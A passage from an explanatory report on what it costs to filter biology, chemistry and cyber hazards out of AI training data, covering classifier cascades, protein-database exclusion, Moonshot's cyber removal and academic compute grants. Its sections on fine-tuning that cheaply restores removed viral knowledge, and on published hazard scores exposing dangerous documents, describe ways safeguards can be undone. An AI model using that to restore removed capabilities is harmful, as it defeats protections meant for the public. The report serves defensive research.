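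Scanning only half of a 15-trillion-token corpus would save about $31,000, too little to justify weaker removal. The main benefit of the reserved weights is protection against misses that the developer doesn't know about. But in the tests with controlled errors, the missing labels were spread at random, whereas a real classifier may miss a whole topic and leave the reserved weights no labelled examples of it to learn from.

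Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes GRAM, says the company hasn't used the method in any production model and may never do so. It adds that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for filtering or removable modules to separate cleanly.

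## How the cost differs for biology, chemistry and cyber

A classifier uses the same amount of compute per token whether it looks for biology, chemistry or hacking. The total compute still differs, because a low-compute first stage can rule out more of the corpus for some hazards than for others, and because some hazards come with ready-made examples. Filtering takes the least compute for models of proteins and genomes, because their training records usually name the organism and a developer can exclude the dangerous ones with a database query. Filtering is probably hardest for hacking, where attack and defence share much of the same text and code.

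### Why one hazard costs more than another

| Material | Distinctive words or labels | Harmless material that looks similar | Possible source of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology in text | Names of organisms and techniques | Medicine, vaccine research, news of outbreaks | Papers chosen by experts |
| Chemistry in text | Several names for each compound | Industrial chemistry, pharmacology, safety advice | Combined weapons sets |
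| Cyber in text and code | Few, because attack tools call ordinary functions | System administration, bug reports, security advice | Text sorted by source |
| Protein and genome sequences | A species label on most records | Related sequences from harmless organisms | The database itself |

The values in the second and third columns determine how much text a keyword list sends to the more expensive stages. EleutherAI's biology list escalated about 17.5% of the tokens, and its classifier flagged about 11% of the documents it received at a threshold of 0.5. At those rates, filtering 15 trillion tokens with a cascade that ends with Claude Haiku 5.5 would cost about $28,500.

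Suppose a cyber keyword list had to send 40% of the tokens to the classifier to reach the same recall, because its terms also appear in ordinary programming text, and the classifier then sent 20% of those to the judge. The classifier's cost would rise from $10,900 to $24,800 and the judge's from $17,600 to $72,000, for a total of about $97,000. The keyword list would also be less worthwhile. Running the classifier on the whole corpus instead would add $37,000, plus the cost of judging anything extra it flagged, and would catch hazardous documents that the list misses.

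Labelling examples can be a large expense for a hazard nobody has worked on before. If experts spend two minutes on each document and charge $100 an hour, labelling 5,000 documents costs about $17,000, more than a quarter of the price of scanning 15 trillion tokens with a 0.4-billion-parameter classifier. Code would probably take longer to label, since the reviewer has to work out what it does before deciding whether it is an attack tool.

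### Proteins and genomes: a query instead of a scan

A protein language model learns from strings of letters in which each letter stands for one amino acid, and a genome model learns from the letters of DNA. Keyword lists and text classifiers are of little use on such data. But biologists have deposited sequences in public databases for decades, and most records include a number that identifies the organism in a standard taxonomy.

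In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (October 2026) tested how well exclusion by species works. They retrained ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models, on UniRef50, a collection of about 50 million sequences, each representing a cluster of similar ones. They identified viral proteins by selecting every sequence whose taxonomy number falls under the branch for viruses. For narrower filters, they also used a database of which viruses infect which hosts.

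| What the filter removes | Sequences removed | Share of the corpus |
|---|---:|---:|
| Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect any eukaryote | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.8% |

(Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi.)

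The taxonomy numbers for 50 million sequences fit in about 200 megabytes, so a laptop could run the first three filters. The fourth takes more work because no label marks a bacterial protein as similar to a viral one. Maiwald and colleagues compared every viral sequence with the rest of the collection and removed the non-viral sequences that matched at 30% or more of their positions. A similarity search can also help filter sequences from soil or seawater that nobody has assigned to an organism.

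The labels still need checking. For a test-only list of especially dangerous viruses, the researchers matched nine entries by hand and deleted one false match. They also added three viruses that cause human disease but had no human host on record.

The experiments used models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each trained on about 315 billion tokens. Training the largest size with every filter was too expensive, so it was trained with only the two widest filters. By the training formula, one run at that size would take about 4,000 H100-hours and cost $11,000, which makes the cost of the query negligible.

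Filtering reduced the models' ability on viral proteins and left their ability on other proteins almost unchanged. One test scores a model's predictions of how mutations affect a protein by their rank correlation with laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect. Removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the largest model's score on viral proteins by 0.124. In another test, models predict which parts of a folded protein touch. Precision fell by 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and rose by 0.6 points on others.

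The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins widened with model size, as it did in Rathi and Radford's text experiments. Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the mutation score on viral proteins by 0.196 for the unfiltered model and by 0.071 for the model trained without viral proteins. On other proteins, both models gained about 0.23.

The effect of filtering varied widely between viral families, which the averages don't show. Retroviruses alone accounted for more than three quarters of the largest model's decline in predicting viral sequences, and they were the only family with a clear decline on the mutation test. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so their performance there had further to fall. The study therefore provides little evidence of how far filtering would set back somebody working on most other families. Maiwald and colleagues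 also trained each model only once, and their tests measure prediction, not the ability to cause harm.

A developer has little reason to choose a narrow filter for protein sequence data. At 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest and had about 1.6 times the effect on viral sequences, with almost no change in how well the model predicted other proteins. Widening a text filter that much would usually do much more damage. A narrow filter also mostly affects the protein families it removes, so the developer has to list every family that matters.

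### Cheap to exclude, cheap to put back

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed, and nearly all the lost ability returned. The most expensive case took 12 to 20 H100-hours, less than half a percent of the compute used to pretrain the same model. At $4 an hour, that would cost $47 to $79. Larger models cost more to restore, so the price might become an obstacle for models far bigger than these.

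The estimate excludes the work of finding suitable sequences, which is reasonable because most are public. Good public databases make it cheap for a developer to exclude sequences from training and for an attacker to reverse that exclusion. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full fine-tuning run of the kind EleutherAI used against its own filtered models would cost only about $50. But an attacker on a text model first has to collect the right documents, and no database sorts them by hazard.

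Developers of two well-known biological models have relied on data exclusion. Evo 2 is a 40-billion-parameter DNA model from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe it in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. They left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data. The model predicts those genomes poorly, and its scores did not correlate with the measured fitness of proteins from human viruses. Evo 2 treats each DNA letter as a token, so scanning its dataset of 8.8 trillion letters with a 0.4-billion-parameter neural classifier would have cost around $36,000. Brixi and colleagues had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so their tests do not show how much of the model's weakness on these viruses is due to the exclusion.

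ESM3-open is a protein model trained on 771 billion tokens. According to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, its developers removed data related to viruses and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. They also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the component that describes what a protein does. Maiwald and colleagues cite tests in which excluding the data made the model substantially worse at predicting viral mutations but hardly affected its performance on other proteins.

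### Chemistry

None of the language-model filters described so far targeted chemistry alone. The weapons filter that Chen and colleagues built at Anthropic covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material together, so any figures for the compute use or performance of a separate chemistry filter are estimates.

For chemistry, the neural scan would take the same compute as for biology, but the keyword stage would probably work less well. A dangerous compound may also be an industrial raw material, and its precursors may be in everyday products, so its name is weaker evidence of a document's purpose than the name of a rare pathogen. The keyword list would have to send more harmless text to the classifier, and the classifier would need plenty of industrial and pharmaceutical writing among its harmless examples.

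Chemistry has a partial equivalent of the species label. Chemists often write a molecule as a line of letters and symbols, in notations such as SMILES. A molecule can have many valid SMILES strings, but free software converts them to one standard form that a program can look up in a list. This takes only CPUs and avoids the problem of multiple names. It works for databases and data files that contain such strings, but not for a web page that describes a reaction in words or shows the molecule as a drawing.

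A developer who filters for biology anyway may want to add chemistry to the same classifier, because the two subjects share many sources and much of their laboratory vocabulary, and one set of ordinary scientific papers can supply harmless examples for both.

### Cyber: what Moonshot removed

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a rare case in which the developer of a very large model has published scores with and without the removal of hacking material. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Andreas Maier's (2026) commentary on the company's launch post, the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily as Moonshot scaled up post-training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the rise to security content scattered through the general mid-training data and to security tasks among the reinforcement learning exercises. It removed both and kept the general coding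 tasks.

Moonshot measured the effect of the removal on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and succeeded if it could make the program run code of the model's choice. The version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts and the released model solved 81.0%, so the share left unsolved doubled from 9.5% to 19%. The test was nearly too easy for both versions, and the difference may be larger on harder attacks. The released model's score is still high for a model intended for public download.

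Independent tests compare the model with its predecessor, Kimi K3. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports these scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|
| CyberGym-E2E-AA (security) | 58% | 95% |
| Cyber Index (security) | 41% | 64% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (general computer tasks) | 13% | 67% |

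The two models differ in many ways besides the removal, so the table doesn't isolate its effect. It does show that a model can become far better at hacking even while its developer is removing hacking material. Besides better programming in general, K3.1 Pro's greater skill at long, multi-step tasks probably helped. A model may develop an unsafe ability from data that a filter has correctly passed as harmless, which Casper and colleagues list as an open problem for data filtering in general.

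The removal doesn't seem to have hurt ordinary programming ability much. Kimi gives the model's Terminal-Bench score as 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, but doesn't include a score for the version without the removal.

Moonshot's goal was also modest. AsiaOne reports that the company told reporters it didn't want its open weights to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is still behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. A filter can miss far more hazardous text if it only has to keep a model slightly behind competing models than if it has to keep the model from learning the material at all.

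According to Maier, the launch post gives no information on training data or compute, so the cost of the removal is unknown, but it was probably small because mid-training and reinforcement learning use far less data than pretraining. If mid-training used a trillion tokens, scanning them with a 0.4-billion-parameter classifier would cost about $4,000. Having Claude Opus 5.5 read 100,000 reinforcement-learning tasks of 20,000 tokens each would cost about the same. Removing hacking material from pretraining as well would require a classifier that can distinguish attack from defence and a scan of the whole corpus, at $62,000 for 15 trillion tokens.

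Sorting code by project could make hazardous code easier to identify, because a project's description often explains what the program is for, while a single file rarely does. A judge that reads only the description and the list of file names needs a small fraction of the tokens, and its label covers every file. However, descriptions can mislead, because developers write their own and many attack tools are described as tools for testing defences.

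### The price of one more hazard

The cost of adding a hazard depends mostly on whether the developer adds it before or after the first scan. These estimates are for 15 trillion tokens and leave out the cost of labelling examples:

| What the developer adds | Before the first scan | After it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Another keyword list | close to nothing | $15–$35 |
| Another fastText classifier | $400–$900 | $400–$900 |
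| Another scoring head on a frozen encoder | close to nothing | $50, with saved embeddings |
| Another hazard in a fine-tuned classifier | close to nothing | $62,000 |
| Another definition for Claude Haiku 5.5 | $150,000 | $900,000 |

Keyword lists and scoring heads are cheap to add beforehand because they can share a single pass over the text.

Adding a head later is cheap only if the developer has saved the embeddings (the encoder's vectors), which take up about 19 terabytes for the 12 billion documents in this corpus. A server with a ten-gigabit connection can read them in just over four hours, which costs about $50 at $11 an hour. This works best with a general encoder that the developer has left frozen, because after fine-tuning on biology, an encoder's vectors may no longer separate attack code from other code. EleutherAI fine-tuned its classifier, so extending that filter to cyber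 would probably require a new scan.

A judge has no such shortcut, because its label applies only to the definition in the prompt. Adding a second 2,000-token definition to the same prompt costs about a sixth as much as a separate pass, because the judge reads each document only once and the provider charges little for cached instructions. Covering all three hazards in one pass would cost $1.2 million, compared with $2.7 million for three passes. The judge may be less accurate with a longer prompt, however, so the developer should first compare its labels on a sample with those from separate prompts.

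A late change costs much less in a cascade, because the developer can run a new keyword list and a new classifier, then send the judge only what they flag. At the rates used above, that would cost about $28,500 for a hazard like biology and $97,000 for one like cyber.

Once the embeddings exist, expert labeling costs far more than computing. The new head costs $50 to run, while the 5,000 expert labels it needs cost about $17,000. Using several filters also discards more harmless text. If three filters each wrongly remove 1% of the 15 trillion tokens, the total loss could reach 450 billion tokens, or somewhat less if the biology and chemistry filters wrongly remove some of the same text.

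## Whether an academic group can afford the filtering

Most academic groups can afford to filter a research corpus of 500 billion tokens, since the scan would take less than a week on four ordinary data-centre processors. Scanning 15 trillion tokens with a small classifier usually requires a grant of time on a national supercomputer. With an eight-billion-parameter classifier, the same scan would cost about $460,000, nearly as much as the $476,000 contract that paid for all of EleutherAI's pretraining runs. Even a group that can pay for the scan may struggle to show that its filter works, because it would need experts' time and would have to train new models.

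### What a typical group has

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and the better-equipped could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% had access to H100s, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. One professor at an American liberal arts college had only a desktop computer with four RTX 3090s, consumer graphics cards that then cost $1,300 each.

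The survey is small and dates from April 2024, but later evidence supports the same conclusion. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) counts the GPUs that researchers report in papers on language processing. Of the 2025 papers that reported a number, only 11.7% used nine or more. The median paper reported hardware with a combined peak speed of 1,248 trillion FLOP per second, equal to that of four A100s. Some of these papers came from companies, which reported more hardware than universities did.

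Four A100s are a reasonable stand-in for a fairly well-equipped laboratory. An A100 has about a third of an H100's peak speed, so a week on four of them provides roughly 210 H100-hours. Many researchers have less, and a few have far more. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) covered both academia and industry. It found that 62% of respondents had fewer than eight GPUs, while 15 of the 229 had more than 85% of all the GPUs.

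Larger universities also run shared clusters. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) reports that those at roughly the top 50 American universities have a few hundred to a few thousand machines, which researchers in every discipline share. Some of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents waited two or three days for GPUs, and 41% couldn't run one job across several machines.

These limits hamper training much more than scanning. A seven-billion-parameter model is hard to train without fast connections between machines, but in a scan each GPU can work through its own documents without communicating with the others. A group can split the corpus into thousands of short jobs and run them whenever a GPU is free. Memory is rarely a problem either. An eight-billion-parameter classifier needs about 16 gigabytes in 16-bit format, which fits on an RTX 3090.

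### Grants of computing time

Governments give researchers time on public supercomputers, usually for free. In the United States, the main programme for AI is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that it supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. Applicants can request any amount, according to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, but the supply is limited. Slides from NAIRR Pilot (2025) list about 1,360 H100-generation processors across five systems. Later NAIRR Pilot slides mark the cloud offers from Amazon, Google and Nvidia as paused.

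Individual centres also make smaller awards. NCSA offers University of Illinois researchers up to 1,000 GPU-hours to get started on its Delta supercomputer (*Types of Delta Allocations*). NCAR offers up to 2,500 GPU-hours to researchers who already have a National Science Foundation grant (*University allocations*), but it is an atmospheric science centre and unlikely to accept a text-filtering project.

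British grants are larger. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* describes a "Gateway" route to Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, that offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months and accepts applications all year. A second route, AI Open Access, offers 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funder, set aside about eight million GPU-hours for the 2026 round, enough for at most 160 projects (*AI open access call*, 2026). Applicants reviewed one another's proposals, and UKRI planned to choose partly at random among the strong ones. The round closed in July. AI safety was not a priority area, so a filtering project would have had to qualify under a heading such as engineering biology or AI for scientific discovery.

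The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking allocates time on supercomputers that the EU and its member states jointly fund. Its *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025) lists grants of 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours over six months for AI in science. A node is one machine in the cluster, and a GPU node in these systems typically has four GPUs. One team received 60,000 node-hours on MeluXina, a supercomputer in Luxembourg with A100 GPUs. *EuroHPC Compute Grant*, a team member's page, values the award at about $300,000.

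The table shows how much text a 0.4-billion-parameter classifier could scan with each of these grants, assuming the realistic speed estimated earlier and A100s for the American and European awards.

| Grant | GPU-hours | Trillion tokens scanned |
|---|---:|---:|
| Illinois start-up award | 1,000 | 0.2 |
| UK Gateway | 10,000 | 6.5 |
| UK AI Open Access, smallest | 50,000 | 33 |
| EuroHPC AI for Science, smallest | 80,000 | 16 |
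| EuroHPC award on MeluXina | 240,000 | 50 |

Researchers don't all have an equal chance of getting such a grant. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the most research-intensive American universities used about three quarters of the computing time on national academic systems between 2014 and 2023. They argue that applying for support is itself a burden, and that it is heaviest for people with large teaching loads and little administrative help. The American system is also changing. The award that funds ACCESS, the programme that allocates time on many of these machines, ends in 2027, and a new centre is still working out how a permanent NAIRR will operate.

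### Four budgets

The next table compares four filtering jobs with these resources. The prices assume rented H100s at $2.74 an hour. For a group that uses its own university's machines, the main burden is waiting time rather than money.

| Filter and corpus | H100-hours | Cost | Time on four A100s | Who could run it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Keyword list, 500 billion tokens | 0 | $1 | No GPU needed | Anyone with a spare disk |
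| Keyword list, then 0.4-billion-parameter classifier, 500 billion | 130 | $360 | 4 days | A laboratory |
| 0.4-billion-parameter classifier, 15 trillion | 23,000 | $62,000 | 2 years | A large university cluster or a national grant |
| 8-billion-parameter classifier, 15 trillion | 170,000 | $460,000 | 15 years | Only a large national grant |

The keyword search takes three to six core-hours, plus the time to read two terabytes from disk. The two-stage filter would take only about 19 days even on the liberal arts college's desktop, assuming the software keeps the GPUs reasonably busy. But EleutherAI's own run took 2,880 GPU-hours, which would be a month on four equally fast GPUs and longer on slower ones.

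The third job is too large for routine use of a university cluster, and it falls between the sizes of two national grants. It would take all 80 H100s in Purdue University's Anvil system for 12 days, which a university might allow once, in a quiet period. At typical utilisation, a Gateway grant would cover less than half of the job. The smallest Open Access grant is more than twice the size needed.

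The estimate in the fourth row may be too low. If the scan ran as inefficiently as the published ones with small classifiers, it would take about 460,000 GPU-hours and cost $1.2 million. Even at 170,000 GPU-hours, it would occupy every H100-class processor on the NAIRR list for five days, and the MeluXina award would cover less than half of it. The largest Open Access grants could cover it, but UKRI asks applicants to show ambition and novelty, and reviewers may not see much of either in a scan that a cascade could do with a tenth of the compute.

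Running the large classifier over a smaller corpus of 500 billion tokens would take about 5,600 H100-hours and cost $15,000, which fits within a Gateway grant. Running it only on text flagged by a keyword list like EleutherAI's would cut the cost to about $2,700.

### Small models make filtering look expensive

Academic groups mostly train small models, so filtering takes a larger share of their compute. *L20-Edu-135M* (Li, 2026) describes an extreme case, a 135-million-parameter model trained at the University of Birmingham on a single Nvidia L20 processor. Training on the first ten billion tokens took about 72 hours. Running a 0.4-billion-parameter classifier over the same text would take almost exactly as much arithmetic, adding about three more days.

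A keyword list that escalated 17.5% of the tokens, as EleutherAI's did, would cut Li's three days to about 12 hours. If Li trained ten models on the same filtered text, even the full three-day scan would add only 10% to the total. Researchers who study filtering nearly always train several models, because they have to compare sizes, thresholds or training methods.

The percentage can also mislead a group deciding what it can afford. Three days on one processor is a small job, whatever share of the project it represents. The 0.83% that EleutherAI reports for its filter is a small share, but it represents more arithmetic than Li used for the entire first stage of training.

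### What small teams have managed

Glarou and Jaggi, two researchers at the Swiss technical university EPFL, published DETER, a study of more durable protection, in November 2026. They trained models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, using one or two GPUs for most sizes and five A100s for the largest. By the training formula, the largest model would need about 90 H100-hours, or two and a half days on the five A100s.

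Glarou and Jaggi's filter was equally modest. They had an open-weight language model label 50,000 web pages as medical or not, by majority of five votes. The model's labels reached an F1 of 0.89 on 300 pages that the researchers labelled by hand. They then trained a simple scoring head on top of a frozen encoder with about 110 million parameters. This classifier's F1 was only 0.78, but it ranked pages well, giving a random medical page a higher score than a random non-medical one 98% of the time. They removed the highest-scoring pages until they had cut 20% of the tokens, a wide margin that makes up for some of the classifier's errors.

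Scanning enough text for the largest model would take about four H100-hours and cost $11. That is more than three times the compute needed to train the smallest model, but about 4% of the compute needed to train the largest. More than 40 versions of the models used the same scores. The extra training step that pushes the model away from medical text adds about 2% to training compute.

Experiments of this size can compare methods, but they can't show whether a filter keeps dangerous knowledge out of a capable model. Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, trained each model once and mostly measured how well the models predicted text. At this scale, a little fine-tuning can also undo the protection. The largest filtered model matched an unfiltered one at predicting medical papers after fine-tuning on about 100,000 tokens of them, or perhaps 17 papers. With the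 extra training step, it needed 2.1 million tokens, still only a few hundred papers. Some of the recovery may come from learning the style of medical papers rather than their content.

*Alignment Pretraining*, by a small non-profit team, worked at a larger scale, with models of 6.9 billion parameters. Tice and colleagues say each training run took about 20,000 H100-hours, twice the limit of a Gateway grant. The Bristol centre that runs Isambard gave them access to it. The keyword filter itself would have cost a few dollars. For their unfiltered model, they started from one that EleutherAI had released instead of pretraining their own. They also say that openly available corpora and training software greatly lowered the barrier to this kind of research. But they lacked the compute to repeat each run and see how much the results varied by chance.

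### What a group can reuse

*Essential-Web v1.0* is probably the most useful shortcut for a very large corpus. Its 24 trillion tokens come with labels that took an estimated $250,000 of GPU time to produce, and anyone can download both from Amazon's registry of open data without an account. Under the licence, users should credit the source and follow Common Crawl's terms.

A group could use the subject labels as the first stage of a cascade, then run a classifier only on text from relevant sciences. Scanning all 24 trillion tokens with a 0.4-billion-parameter classifier would cost about $100,000. If the labels placed 10% of the text in relevant sciences, scanning only that part would cost about $10,000, which fits within a Gateway grant. This method could miss hazardous passages on pages labelled as hobby forums or news sites. A keyword search of the other 90% would catch some of these pages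 with very little extra compute.

Filtered corpora are harder to reuse because each one reflects somebody else's definition of what to remove. Tice and colleagues released theirs, but it excludes writing about AI, so it doesn't help a group concerned with pathogens. EleutherAI released its training data, models and filtering code for hazardous biology. A group can start from these if it accepts EleutherAI's broad definition, but it has to build its own classifier if it wants a narrower definition or a filter for chemistry.

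The released models may save another group more money than the data does. EleutherAI published checkpoints from just before the annealing stage, for models trained with and without filtering. Another group could start from these and run only the annealing stage, which would take about 1,400 H100-hours and cost $3,900, compared with $43,000 for a full run. This would suit a study of how to filter scientific papers, which are common in the annealing text, but it couldn't be used to test a new filter for the first 500 billion tokens.

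Most published classifiers classify pages by educational value, quality or topic. A group can reuse the encoder from one of these classifiers, but none of them separates a dangerous protocol from an ordinary one. For that, the group still needs a written definition of the hazard and labelled examples, including harmless documents that resemble hazardous ones. It also has to choose a threshold on its own corpus and estimate how much hazardous content the filter misses.

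If a group published its hazard scores, people could use them to find the most dangerous documents, a problem that topic labels don't have. Publishing only the filtered corpus doesn't fully solve this, because anyone with the original could compare the two and recover what the filter removed. A loose filter reveals less, since most of what it removes is harmless. A group with a precise filter might do better to share the filtered corpus only with vetted researchers, although that would limit how many groups could split the cost of the scan.

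### What the scan budget leaves out

A group might build a two-stage biology filter for 500 billion tokens and test it the way EleutherAI did. The labour costs are again based on an assumed $100 an hour for experts, plus $10,000 a month for an engineer.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---:|
| Keyword search and classifier scan | $360 |
| Compute for building the classifier | $350 |
| Expert labels for 5,000 documents | $17,000 |
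| Expert review of 1,500 documents in an audit | $5,000 |
| Three months of an engineer's time | $30,000 |
| Training one filtered and one unfiltered model | $86,000 |
| **Total** | **$139,000** |

The scan accounts for about 0.3% of the total cost. Training costs more than everything else combined, and at least two models are needed. EleutherAI's $476,000 contract would pay for about 11 full runs at $2.74 an hour. The group needed several runs because it tested different combinations of filters and also trained on deliberately corrupted biology texts.

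Smaller models would need less compute to train, but they may score too low even without filtering for the test to detect a difference. EleutherAI trained its models only until the unfiltered version reached about 50% on the biology part of WMDP, which took 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens. One such run would take about 81 days on eight H100s, which is more GPUs than most academics have. In Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, only 17% of respondents said they ran pretraining experiments even with models below one billion parameters.

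A group may be able to avoid most of the cost of expert labels. EleutherAI took its hazardous biology papers from a set of 24,453 collected for WMDP. Researchers have to register and apply for access, so a new group can't count on having the papers at the start of a project. A similar collection exists for hacking. A group working on chemistry would probably have to find and label its own examples, and a computer science department may not know anyone qualified to do it. Small teams use medicine as a stand-in partly because it avoids this problem.

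Storage matters more as the corpus grows. According to ACCESS's *NCSA Delta GPU (Delta GPU)*, a project on Delta gets one terabyte of working disk space by default and up to 100 on request. Even a 500-billion-token corpus needs more than the default. A 15-trillion-token corpus takes up 60 terabytes, so a second uncompressed copy would exceed the 100-terabyte limit. Downloading the corpus over a one-gigabit campus connection would take five and a half days, and keeping it in commercial cloud storage at two cents per gigabyte would cost about $1,200 a month.

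Engineering time can easily cost more than the processor time it saves. Making EleutherAI's scan as efficient as the estimate in the table would save about $7,500 of GPU time, equal to three weeks of an engineer's pay. The engineering is easier to justify at 15 trillion tokens, where doubling the speed of a small classifier would save about $31,000.

Grants of computing time rarely pay for staff or storage. UKRI's call funds neither, and UKRI reserves the right to pause a project when the government needs the machine. A group with 50,000 free GPU-hours but no money for experts could scan a huge corpus and still not know how much hazardous text remained in it.

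### Are the cheap forms enough?

Filtering is arguably affordable for academic groups because they train on relatively little data. A group that trains on 500 billion tokens has no reason to scan 15 trillion, and it can afford to run nearly every method on 500 billion, including an eight-billion-parameter classifier. EleutherAI's results also suggest that more expensive methods may add little protection, since the second stage of its filter mainly kept harmless scientific text from being removed.

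The argument that academic groups can't afford the filtering is strongest for those that want to produce something developers of large models could use. A keyword list that wrongly removes several per cent of a corpus is tolerable in an experiment, but would waste over a trillion tokens in a full-scale corpus. Testing whether a large model can learn from the few hazardous documents missed by a filter that uses little compute would require training runs far beyond any academic budget. On this view, universities can afford to invent filters but have to rely on companies to test them properly.

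The second argument seems right about testing but seems to overstate the difficulty of the scan. An academic group could filter a 15-trillion-token public corpus with a small classifier, then train two models the size of EleutherAI's, one on a sample of the filtered text and one on a sample of the unfiltered text. The filtering and training would take about 54,000 H100-hours, slightly more than the smallest UK Open Access grant and less than 4% of the largest. Funding experts to define the hazard and check the results would probably be harder than obtaining the GPU-hours.
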